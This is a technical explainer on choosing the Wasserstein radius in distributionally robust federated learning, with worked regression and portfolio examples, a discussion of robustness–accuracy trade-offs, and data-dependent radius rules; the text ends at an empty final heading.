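# Choosing the Wasserstein radius in distributionally robust federated learning

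## What the radius controls in federated training

Distributionally robust federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately, with some protection in case later data differ from the training data. It does this by training against the worst distribution of data within a chosen distance of the training data, called the radius (ρ). A small radius leaves the model vulnerable to an unrepresentative sample or a change in the data, while a large one protects against changes that may never happen and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary data.

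In federated learning, clients such as phones, sensors or hospitals keep their own records and send a central server only model updates or summaries. The standard procedure is FedAvg (federated averaging), which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi (2021) describe the procedure in *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging*: clients take several gradient steps on their own data, a subset of them send their models to the server, and the server averages these models and sends the result out for another round. Averaging only after several local steps reduces communication, which matters when the clients are phones on slow connections.

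FedAvg aims at empirical risk minimisation, which means finding the model with the lowest average loss on the training records:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{n_i}{n}\left(\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z \in D_i} \ell(z,\theta)\right)$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on record z, D_i is the set of client i's n_i records, and n is the total number of records across all m clients. The n_i cancel, so every record counts equally. Training minimises the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which places probability 1/n on each record.

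The data the model meets in use will not follow the empirical distribution of the n training records, since another n records from the same clients would be different. Minimising the training loss makes this worse, because it picks parameters that happen to look good on that one sample. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) discuss this effect, usually called the optimizer's curse, in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. On average the training loss is no higher than the best achievable loss, while the loss in use is never lower than it. As Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) point out in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, whether a phone takes part in training can depend on whether it is online or charging, so a federated sample may also come from the wrong mix of users.

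### Distance, ball and worst case

Specifying how far the data may drift requires a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose a client has four readings, 1, 2, 2 and 5, each carrying a quarter of the mass, and a second data set has readings 1, 2, 3 and 7. Moving one quarter from 2 to 3 and another from 5 to 7 gives the smallest average, so the Wasserstein distance is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 0.75. Moving the 2 to 7 and the 5 to 3 would also produce the second data set, but with an average of 1.75.

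The general definition has an exponent p ≥ 1:

$$W_p(P,Q) = \left( \inf_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big] \right)^{1/p}$$

The infimum is over all transport plans π, which are the joint distributions with marginals P and Q, and d(z, z′) is the distance between points z and z′. The example used p = 1. Setting p = 2 gives long moves more weight, and the distance between the same two data sets becomes √1.25 ≈ 1.12. A radius of 1 therefore includes the second data set when p = 1 but not when p = 2, so it is risky to copy a value of ρ from one paper to another without checking p.

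The Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution Q with W_p(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ. At its centre sits the nominal distribution P̂, usually the empirical distribution of one client or of all clients pooled. The ball is the simplest form of ambiguity set, the set of distributions against which the model trains. A model's worst-case risk is its largest expected loss over that set, and robust training looks for the model that makes this as small as possible:

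$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(z,\theta)\big]$$

Kuhn and colleagues read the problem as a zero-sum game. The learner picks θ, then a fictitious adversary picks Q on a transport budget of ρ. With p = 1 and ρ = 0.75, the adversary in the example can shift all four readings by 0.75, or one reading by 3, or carry 1% of the mass 75 units away. Under p = 2 that same 1% can travel only 7.5 units. The damage depends on the model as well as the budget: if the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst-case risk exceeds the ordinary training loss by at most Lρ when p = 1, and by no more than that for larger p. (Several federated algorithms do not fix ρ at all. They charge the adversary a price γ per unit of transport cost and let the distance follow.)

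When ρ is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution, which is called coverage, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true risk, as Le and Malick (2025) explain in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*. The bound holds for every model at once, including the one that training selects.

### The units of the radius

The radius ρ has meaning only relative to the ground metric d. If each record holds a person's height, ρ = 1 lets the adversary move everyone's height by a metre when heights are in metres, but only by a centimetre when they are in centimetres. A common fix is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, so that ρ is measured roughly in standard deviations. In federated training, all clients need the same scaling, which takes some coordination because they do not show each other their data.

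Labels need a price of their own. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, write the cost of turning a record with features x and label y into one with x′ and y′ as

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \lVert x-x'\rVert + \kappa\,\lvert y-y'\rvert$$

The adversary can distort only the features when κ = ∞, but it can also change labels when κ is finite. Suppose p = 1 and the two classes are coded as +1 and −1, so that flipping a label uses a transport distance of 2κ. With a radius of ρ = 0.1, the adversary can flip 5% of the labels if κ = 1. If κ = 0.1, the same radius lets it flip half of them, which makes the training problem close to hopeless.

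Neither choice of κ is obviously right. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that κ = ∞ reproduces classical regularisation in regression. This choice assumes that the recorded outputs have no uncertainty, which they find odd, but the assumption may still be a sensible approximation for a carefully labelled data set.

### Three distances under one radius

The radius has to span the distance from the training data to the data the model will meet in deployment. Call the pooled training data P̂. Let P be the true distribution of the clients that supplied them, in the same shares. Let P′ be the distribution across the clients that will use the model, as they are at training time, and let Q be what those clients produce later on. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

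$$W(\hat P,Q) \;\le\; \underbrace{W(\hat P,P)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{W(P,P')}_{\text{client differences}} + \underbrace{W(P',Q)}_{\text{later shift}}$$

Sampling error is the gap between a finite sample and the distribution it was drawn from. It shrinks as the clients collect more records, at a rate that depends heavily on the number of features.

Collecting more records does not shrink the differences between clients. Mohri and colleagues imagine a model trained on expensive phones, whose owners are 70% technical users and 30% others, and then deployed on a wider market where the shares are 5% and 95%. If each kind of user behaves the same way on both kinds of phone, the p = 1 distance between the two mixes is exactly 0.65 times the distance between technical and other users. A million more records from the expensive phones would not change that distance. Liu, Li and colleagues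 (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, measure client heterogeneity by δ, the largest Wasserstein distance between any two clients' true distributions. If the model serves the same clients in different proportions, the client-difference term is at most δ.

Recruiting more clients can bring the training distribution closer to the deployment distribution even when collecting more records per client cannot. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, model clients as random draws from a population, and under that assumption the two distributions converge as more clients join. Without it, more clients may not help. If phones that charge overnight differ systematically from phones that do not, adding more phones that charge overnight does not bring the training data any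 closer to data from the others.

Later shift covers changes that happen after training, such as new cameras, new habits or deliberate attacks. It cannot be measured from data collected before the change, so this part of the radius depends on a forecast or on judgement.

As a made-up example, if sampling error is 0.4, client differences are 0.3 and later shift is 0.2, a radius of 0.9 is enough. Unlimited records from the same clients would eliminate only the sampling error, so the radius could fall to 0.5 but no further. A rule that sends ρ to zero as the sample grows is therefore sound only if client differences and later shift are negligible. The sum is an upper bound, and because movements can cancel, a radius of 0.9 may be larger than necessary. The inequality also does not hold for every transport cost, because for general costs, as Kuhn and colleagues note, the Wasserstein distance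 may not be a metric.

A single radius makes the same allowance for uncertainty for a client with fifty records as for one with fifty thousand. Liu and colleagues object that a single ball around a representative distribution combines the clients' separate uncertainties, which makes it hard to find a radius large enough to cover plausible deployments and small enough to avoid excessive caution.

### The two extremes

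At ρ = 0 the ball contains only the empirical distribution of the training data, and the min-max problem reduces to ordinary empirical risk minimisation. If all possible records lie in a bounded region and ρ is at least the region's diameter, the ball contains every distribution on that region, so the training data no longer affect the solution. A large radius has a similar effect in linear regression on unbounded data. With labels fixed, the robust problem of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues becomes the average training loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's weights, and the penalty grows in proportion to ρ. A very large radius should therefore push the weights towards zero, until the model predicts nearly the same thing for every input.

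Useful values of ρ lie in between. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning*, treat ρ as a hyperparameter to tune, for instance by cross-validation. Tuning it requires deciding what to measure.

### Which accuracy?

The word "generalisation" often refers to any of three quantities. Clean accuracy is performance on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. Accuracy under shift is performance on data from a different distribution. The finite-sample generalisation gap is how much worse the model does on new records than on training records from the same source.

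Suppose a model scores 95% on its training records, 90% on held-out records from the same clients (its clean accuracy), 84% on clients that took no part in training, and 70% once those clients replace their cameras. The finite-sample gap is the 5-point difference between the first two scores. A modest radius might narrow that gap and raise clean accuracy, as other regularisers do. It might instead raise accuracy after the camera change to 75% while lowering clean accuracy to 87%. A paper could report either result as better generalisation, but the two results support quite different choices of ρ.

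Yuan and colleagues separate two of these effects by excluding some clients from training (20%, say) and holding out a share of each remaining client's records. The out-of-sample gap is the drop in performance from the training records to the held-out records of the same clients. The participation gap is the further drop to the excluded clients. They found significant participation gaps on all six tasks, four in image classification and two in text prediction. Hu and colleagues, however, use "participation error" for the out-of-sample gap, according to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025). *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) still bounds the two gaps separately.

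Researchers often simulate clients by splitting a standard data set so that each client gets a different share of each label. Yuan found that, on handwritten digits, this produced clients with more varied labels than a split by actual writer, but a much smaller participation gap. The simulated clients differed in which digits they had but not in handwriting. A radius tuned on such a split could easily be too small for real clients.

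### Reweighting clients instead of moving data

Not every robust federated method has a radius. In agnostic federated learning, Mohri and colleagues let the adversary choose only the mixture weights λ, the shares in which the clients' distributions are combined:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda} \; \sum_{k} \lambda_k L_k(\theta)$$

where L_k is the average loss on client k's records. The adversary can make a neglected client count for everything, but it cannot produce a record that no client holds. Their smallest example has two clients and a single input. One client always sees class 1, and the other sees classes 0 and 1 equally often. A model trained on the equal pool gives class 1 a probability of ¾, which leaves the mixed client with a log loss of about 0.84. Predicting ½ brings the worse of the two clients' losses down to 0.69. More data would not close this difference, because it comes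 entirely from the weights.

The original algorithm needs communication at every step. Deng and colleagues removed that requirement in DRFA (distributionally robust federated averaging) by letting clients take several local steps between rounds. The server samples clients according to the current λ and averages their models. It then collects losses from a random group of clients at a randomly chosen intermediate model and shifts weight towards those with high losses. Liu and colleagues observe that both methods still evaluate each client on its recorded sample. The methods therefore don't guard against sampling error within a client or later shifts that reweighting existing records can't reproduce.

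## A one-variable regression worked through at several radii

A linear regression with one input is simple enough to solve by hand at every radius. Suppose a sensor reading x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the quantity to predict is y = x + e, where the noise e is independent of x and has mean 0 and variance 0.25. The model predicts θx and the loss is the squared error, so training only has to choose the slope θ. Assume for now that the clients' pooled data match the true distribution exactly.

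On unshifted data, the average loss is the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta x)^2\big] = (1-\theta)^2 + 0.25$$

The best slope is 1, and the remaining error of 0.25 is pure noise.

The adversary can move x but not y, within a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ with p = 2, so it can replace each x with some x′ as long as the average of (x′ − x)² is at most ρ². With p = 1, every slope except 0 would have an infinite worst-case risk, because the adversary could move a fraction m of the mass a distance ρ/m. This would add roughly θ²ρ²/m to the average squared error, which grows without limit as m shrinks.

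### The worst-case risk

After the move, the error on a record is (y − θx) − θ(x′ − x). The root-mean-square of a sum is never more than the sum of the root-mean-squares (Minkowski's inequality), so

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\theta x')^2\big]} \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)} + \rho\,|\theta|$$

The adversary can reach this bound by moving each reading in proportion to the error the model already makes on it:

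$$x' = x - \mathrm{sign}(\theta)\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)}}\,(y-\theta x)$$

This uses up the budget exactly and multiplies every error by the same factor, 1 + ρ|θ|/√MSE(θ). The worst-case risk is therefore

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(y-\theta x)^2\big] = \Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}(\theta)} + \rho\,|\theta|\Big)^2$$

At θ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, for instance, the adversary subtracts each record's noise from its reading. For a record with x = 1.0 and y = 1.3, this lowers x to 0.7 and doubles the model's error from 0.3 to 0.6. Every other error doubles too, so the average squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.

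The term ρ|θ| is a regulariser, a penalty on large weights. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, prove the same formula for any number of features, with a norm of the weight vector in place of |θ|. (Their δ is ρ².) The norm depends on how we measure the distance the adversary moves a data point. If we use Euclidean distance, the penalty is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If we use the largest change in any one feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, and the robust problem becomes the square-root lasso, an established regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero.

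### Too small and too large

A negative slope makes both terms worse, so only θ ≥ 0 matters. Setting the derivative of √MSE(θ) + ρθ to zero gives

$$\frac{1-\theta}{\sqrt{(1-\theta)^2+0.25}} = \rho \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-\theta = \frac{0.5\,\rho}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where 0.5 is the standard deviation of the noise. Substituting this back gives a clean error of 0.25/(1 − ρ²). The solution is valid until the slope reaches 0, at ρ = √0.8 ≈ 0.894, and for any larger radius the slope stays at 0.

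Now suppose the data in deployment can lie up to 0.5 away from the training distribution, in whatever direction increases the model's error most. The last column of the table gives (√MSE(θ) + 0.5θ)² at the slope θ that each training radius produces.

| Training radius ρ | Slope θ | Clean error | Worst-case error under a true shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.253 | 0.955 |
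| 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.333 | 0.871 |
| 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.694 | 1.00 |
| 0.894 or more | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Worst-case error is lowest when the training radius equals the true shift, because that is the case the training optimises for. Radii of 0 and 0.8 give the same worst-case error, but the clean error is nearly three times as high at 0.8, so that radius is strictly worse than no robustness. At radius 0, the model relies on x so heavily that moving x doubles its errors. At 0.8, moving x does little further damage because the model has already lost most of its accuracy, with an error of 0.694 before any shift. From 0.894 upwards, the model predicts 0 whatever the value of x.

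Raising the radius from 0 to 0.1 reduces the worst-case error by 0.045 and increases the clean error by less than 0.003, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 reduces the worst-case error by only 0.006 and increases the clean error by 0.036. Someone who thinks a shift of 0.5 is possible but unlikely might reasonably choose a radius well below 0.5.

The table is also based on the most damaging shift of its size, and real shifts may be milder. If every sensor starts to read 0.5 too high, the Wasserstein distance is again exactly 0.5, but the offset does not depend on the noise, and the error is MSE(θ) + 0.25θ². That is 0.50 for a model trained at radius 0, 0.46 at radius 0.5 and 0.72 at radius 0.8. The error is lowest, at 0.45, for a radius of about 0.37. So even if the distance were known exactly, setting ρ equal to it would be somewhat too cautious here.

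The cut-off at 0.894 depends on labels being fixed. Blanchet and colleagues also treat an adversary that can move both x and y, with changes measured by Euclidean distance in the two together. The penalty then becomes ρ√(θ² + 1), and at ρ = 1 the best slope is ⅔, compared with 0 when labels are fixed. Moving y does damage that no choice of slope prevents, so shrinking the slope helps less, and the best slope never reaches 0 at any finite radius.

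Le and Malick identify a related threshold for data confined to a bounded region. For each model, they compute the average transport cost from each record to the nearest point where that model's loss is highest. The critical radius is the smallest of these averages across the models considered. Beyond it, at least one model's worst-case risk equals its maximum loss over the region, and their generalisation guarantee becomes vacuous. The readings in the example are not confined to such a region, so the theorem does not cover them, but the failure is much the same.

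### When shrinkage improves clean accuracy

So far robustness has only raised the clean error, because the training data matched the true distribution and there was no sampling error to correct. Now suppose the slope that best fits the training records is off by 0.3, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and everything else about the sample stays the same. Robust training with ρ = 0.3 then moves the fitted slope 0.157 closer to zero, or all the way to zero if its magnitude was below 0.157. Since x has variance 1, the excess error on new, unshifted data is the squared difference between the fitted slope and the true one.

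If the true slope is 0, the sample slope is 0.3 or −0.3, and ordinary training has an excess error of 0.09. Robust training shrinks the slope to 0.143 or −0.143 and reduces the excess error to 0.020. If the true slope is 1, the sample slopes of 1.3 and 0.7 become 1.143 and 0.543. The excess error falls from 0.09 to 0.020 in the first case but rises from 0.09 to 0.209 in the second, so the average rises from 0.09 to 0.115.

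Shrinkage helps when it removes more noise than signal. With these numbers, a radius of 0.3 improves clean accuracy on average if the true slope is below about 0.4. Nobody knows the true slope in advance, but when a model has hundreds of features, there is often good reason to expect most of the true weights to be near zero.

A simulation by Blanchet and colleagues is close to this case. Their data had 300 features, of which only three affected the outcome, and noise with a variance of 100. With 350 training records, ordinary least squares had an average test error of 703, while the robust version, with a radius set by their own formula, had 123. With 10,000 records, the errors were nearly equal, at 108 and 106. They also used real data on diabetes patients, with 64 features and 142 training records. The robust model's training error was more than twice that of least squares (0.58 against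 0.26), but its test error was less than half (0.60 against 1.38). None of these tests involved a shift, so the radius acted as an ordinary regulariser.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against the radius. They trained linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible, on 500 images of two similar handwritten digits, then tested them on 12,000 other images and averaged the results over 100 trials. A wide range of positive radii gave higher accuracy than a radius of zero. The best results came when flipping a label added 0.25 to the adversary's transport distance. The accuracy curve also had a noticeably wider plateau around the best radius in that case than when labels could not be flipped, which is useful in practice because a rough guess at ρ is good enough.

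### Beyond linear models

The size of a neural network's weights is a poor guide to how much a small movement of the data can raise the loss. *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (An and Gao, 2021) gives a more general penalty based on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data, which measures how quickly the loss changes as a record moves. When p > 1 and the loss is smooth enough, the worst-case risk is approximately the average loss plus ρ times the typical size of this gradient.

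The derivative of (y − θx)² with respect to x is −2θ(y − θx), and its root-mean-square is 2|θ|√MSE(θ). Treating the radius ρ as a penalty on this gradient therefore approximates the worst-case risk as MSE(θ) + 2ρ|θ|√MSE(θ), which omits the last term of the exact risk, ρ²θ². At θ = 1, the approximation gives 0.35 for ρ = 0.1, where the exact value is 0.36, and 0.75 for ρ = 0.5, where the exact value is 1.00. The approximation works well for small radii but increasingly understates the worst-case risk as the radius grows.

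### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers have argued about this question since 2018, mostly for image classifiers and for an adversary that can move every record by up to a fixed distance ε, which corresponds to a Wasserstein ball with p = ∞. This adversary is weaker than the one in the regression, which could move some records less in order to move others farther.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a classification problem where accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many others are each only weakly related to it. With 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class, their average identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An adversary that can shift each feature by 0.06 reverses all the means, so a classifier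 that relies on the average is almost always wrong. Their theorem shows that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy against this adversary. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the adversary. More data cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the distribution is known.

Their experiments also agree with the shrinkage calculation. With few training images, adversarial training (training on worst-case perturbed images) improved accuracy on unperturbed images, most clearly for handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the adversarially trained models were less accurate than the ordinary ones.

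Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images differ from this constructed problem. They measured how close images with different labels are in four standard data sets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the closest two such images in the training set differ by 0.212 at the pixel where they differ most, on a scale from 0 to 1, while researchers usually test with perturbations of 0.031. If classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations up to ε. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods. The robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two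 of them and improved test accuracy.

This is good evidence that the usual image benchmarks don't force a trade-off, at least at the usual perturbation sizes. It is weaker evidence for Wasserstein balls with a finite p, because these limit only the average movement. With p = 1 and ρ = 0.031, an adversary could move 15% of the images by 0.212, far enough to turn them into images from another class if that many lie so close to the boundary. With p = 2, it could move about 2% of them that far. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured separation between samples, and that the underlying distributions may be closer together.

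In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow classifiers of any shape and compare the most robust one with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. They prove that the two decision boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. Because the classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary, shifting it by order ε should raise the clean error by only order ε² under their assumptions. The regression's clean error also grows quadratically, by about 0.25ρ² for small ρ.

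The 19% limit applies to any classifier, so the classifier's flexibility cannot reconcile the two results, although Morris and colleagues contrast theirs with earlier work on simple classifiers and describe the problem of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers. The size of the perturbation probably explains more. The limit requires an adversary strong enough to shift the weak features of one class exactly onto those of the other, while the bound of Morris and colleagues is informative only when ε is small compared with the structure of the data. Their finite-sample version requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) records, where d is the number of features and C is between 1.5 and 3. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10¹⁵ records, ignoring constants.

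*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy as hard to handle in practice, and lists extra unlabelled data among the things that ease it. However, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a simplified version of the networks behind language models and outside a special case, any positive perturbation budget leaves a fixed loss of clean accuracy even with unlimited data.

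The conflict is easier to settle for regression with noisy outcomes. In the one-variable example, the only predictor with a clean error of 0.25 is x itself, and its worst-case error under a shift of 0.5 is 1.00. A slope of 0.711 lowers the worst-case error to 0.871. The best predictor against the shift, linear or not, must therefore have a clean error above 0.25. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives the trade-off for linear regression with many features and finds that it remains even with infinite data and computing power.

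*Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) does the same for a Wasserstein adversary and traces the Pareto curve, the set of models for which neither the clean nor the worst-case error can fall without the other rising. The curve depends on how strongly the features are related. At its most robust end, both errors rise as that dependence goes from small to moderate, then fall as it increases further. In the one-variable example with a true shift of 0.5, training at radii from 0 to 0.5 produces the models on this curve. Training at a radius above 0.5 produces a model off the curve, and reducing the radius would lower both errors.

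## How the radius should shrink as data grows

The regression example treated the sampling error, which is the distance between a sample and the distribution that produced it, as known. In practice it is unknown, but it tends to shrink as records accumulate. A radius that only has to cover sampling error should therefore shrink too, at a rate that depends on what the radius must guarantee. If the ball must contain the true distribution, halving the radius can require about a thousand times as many records when the data have ten features. Four times as many are often enough if the worst-case risk only has to exceed the true risk.

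### A portfolio of ten assets

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, measured the effect of the radius in a simulated market with ten assets. A single investor holds all the data, so the experiment is not federated and sampling error is the only reason for robustness.

Each asset's yearly return is the sum of a market-wide component and an asset-specific one. The mean of the asset-specific component rises from 3% for the first asset to 30% for the tenth, and its risk rises with it. The investor divides the money among the assets to minimise the average loss plus ten times the average of the worst 20% of losses. The training data are 30, 300 or 3,000 past returns, and the ambiguity set is a ball around them with p = 1. Since the simulated returns follow a normal distribution, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could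 calculate the true risk of any portfolio. They repeated each experiment with 200 different training sets.

At every sample size, the true risk fell as the radius increased from zero, reached a minimum and then rose. At large radii, the portfolio approached an equal split between the ten assets, regardless of the training data.

The worst-case risk also gives the investor a certificate, an upper bound on the true risk that can be computed from the training data alone. Its reliability is the share of training sets for which the true risk is below the bound. Reliability never fell as the radius grew, and it rose steeply towards 1 near the radius with the lowest true risk. The true risk kept falling until the certificate was almost always right, and then started to rise. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn saw this pattern in all their simulations but could not prove it, so it may not hold for other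 losses.

An investor doesn't know the true risk and has to choose the radius from the data. With the holdout method, the investor trains on 80% of the records at each candidate radius, from 0 to 0.9, and keeps the radius that does best on the other 20%. With 30 records, this leaves six for validation, and the worst 20% of six losses amounts to little more than one year's loss. Five-fold cross-validation repeats the procedure with a different fifth held out each time, averages the five chosen radii and retrains on all the records. It gave slightly better portfolios and much more reliable certificates than the holdout method, but took five times as much computation. Each of the five radii is chosen for a training set with only 80% of the records, so their average should be somewhat too large for the full set, by about 12% if the ideal radius shrinks as n^(−1/2).

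The radius with the best performance can still have an unreliable certificate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore also chose radii to meet a target reliability, using 50 bootstrap resamples (samples of the same size drawn from the training data with replacement). Each resample omits about a third of the records on average, and the omitted records serve as its validation data. They chose the smallest radius whose certificate exceeded the validation estimate in at least 90% of the resamples, or 75% for a weaker target. The actual reliability was noticeably above the target in both cases, possibly because the resamples overlap and are not independent.

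All of these radii shrank roughly as n^(−1/2). So did the best possible radius, which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn could find because they knew the true distribution. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in records, from 30 to 3,000, cuts the radius to a tenth.

### The coverage rule

The certificate is valid whenever the ball contains the true distribution P, because the adversary can then choose P. A ball that contains P with 95% probability therefore gives a certificate that is valid with at least 95% probability.

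The Kullback–Leibler divergence is another common measure of the difference between distributions. If the data are continuous, a Kullback–Leibler ball around the training data cannot contain P, however large its radius. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, such a ball contains only distributions that give positive probability to every training record. P gives zero probability to any single record when the data are continuous.

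For Wasserstein balls, the necessary radius follows from a result in probability theory. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound the probability that a sample lies more than a given distance from its source. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn this bound into a radius. With p = 1, more than two features and enough records, the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − β if

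$$\rho_n(\beta) = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2\, n}\right)^{1/d}$$

where d is the number of quantities in each record and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Halving this radius takes 2^d times the data, which is 1,024 times for d = 10. Extra confidence costs much less. If c₁ were 1, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence would raise the radius by only 9%.

The rate is this slow because data in many dimensions are sparse. Fournier and Guillin consider n records spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube and divide the cube into about n small cubes with sides proportional to n^(−1/d). With a fixed probability, the records miss half of the small cubes. Much of the probability mass in an empty small cube must travel a distance of order n^(−1/d) to reach the nearest record. No proof can improve the rate for such data, because the sample is that far from the true distribution. If ten features are spread evenly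 between 0 and 1, a volume calculation shows that any sample of 1,000 records is at least 0.41 from the true distribution in Euclidean distance, and any sample of a million is at least 0.21 away.

Other distributions are easier to estimate. If every record takes one of only two possible values, the sample can differ from the true distribution only in their proportions, and the p = 1 distance falls as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. Fournier and Guillin also note that convergence is faster than n^(−1/d) for singular distributions, which include data concentrated on a lower-dimensional surface. Photographs may be close to this case because neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so using the number of pixels as d probably overstates the difficulty.

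With p = 2, convergence can be slow even in one dimension. Suppose half the true mass sits at each of two points one unit apart. The proportions in a sample of 10,000 records are typically off by about 0.004, and that share of the mass must move one unit. The p = 1 distance is then 0.004, but the p = 2 distance is its square root, 0.063. The latter falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

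The rule also assumes that extreme values are very rare. Formally, the expectation of exp(‖z‖^a) must be finite for some a > 1, where ‖z‖ is the size of a record. Bounded data, such as pixel values, always satisfy this condition, but incomes or insurance claims may not. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on d, a and the value of that expectation, which nobody can calculate without knowing P. Given those quantities, the constants can be calculated from the proof, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn warn that the resulting ball is larger than necessary and recommend cross-validation or the bootstrap instead.

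Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, gives explicit bounds on the average distance between a sample and its source. These bounds yield a usable radius when the data lie in a region of known diameter D. Changing one record changes the p = 1 distance by at most D/n, so McDiarmid's inequality for functions of independent variables limits how far the distance is likely to exceed its average. A ball around the sample contains P with at least 95% probability if its radius is the average distance plus 1.22D/√n. This radius has no unknown constants, but it still shrinks slowly because the average distance falls as n^(−1/d).

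### Certifying the loss without coverage

Kuhn and colleagues remark that coverage, meaning that the ball contains P, is sufficient for a valid certificate but not necessary, and that the smallest valid radius often shrinks much faster than the radius needed for coverage. The ball only needs to contain some distribution on which the model does at least as badly as on P.

In the earlier example with ten evenly spread features, a model whose loss is the value of the first feature has a true risk of 0.5. With 1,000 records, the sample average falls more than 0.015 below this in only 5% of samples. If features can move outside their original range, an adversary with a radius of 0.015 can add 0.015 to the first feature of every record, which raises the average loss by 0.015. The certificate is therefore valid with 95% probability, even though the ball never contains the true distribution, which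 is at least 0.41 from the empirical one.

The model is chosen after seeing the data, so the certificate has to hold for every candidate at once. Suppose each candidate's loss is a weighted sum of the features, w·x. The worst-case risk is the average loss on the sample plus ρ‖w‖, and it is at least the true risk for every w as long as ρ is at least the distance between the sample mean of the features and their true mean. That distance is below 0.039 in about 95% of samples of 1,000 records.

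| Records | Least possible distance from the sample to P | Radius to certify one fixed loss | Radius to certify all weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.0047 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.00047 | 0.0012 |

The radius grows with the variety of the candidate models. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the p = 1 distance between the sample and P is the largest gap between sample average and true average over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Certifying all these functions at once therefore requires a ball that contains P, so the radius again shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d). Weighted sums are a tiny part of this class, but a large neural network can approximate many more of its members. Even if the network's radius falls as n^(−1/2), the constant in front could therefore be large at realistic sample sizes.

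The radius can also change the certificate without changing the model. For p = 1, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that if the loss is convex in the data and the data are unrestricted, the worst-case risk is the average training loss plus ρ times the greatest steepness of the loss. If this steepness is the same for every decision, as when a shop orders stock before it knows the demand, the robust and ordinary problems have the same solutions at every radius. Similarly, the radius has no effect on the solutions in regression with absolute-error loss when the adversary can move only the labels. Cross-validation on accuracy cannot choose a radius in these cases, because every radius gives the same predictions.

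### What the faster rates require

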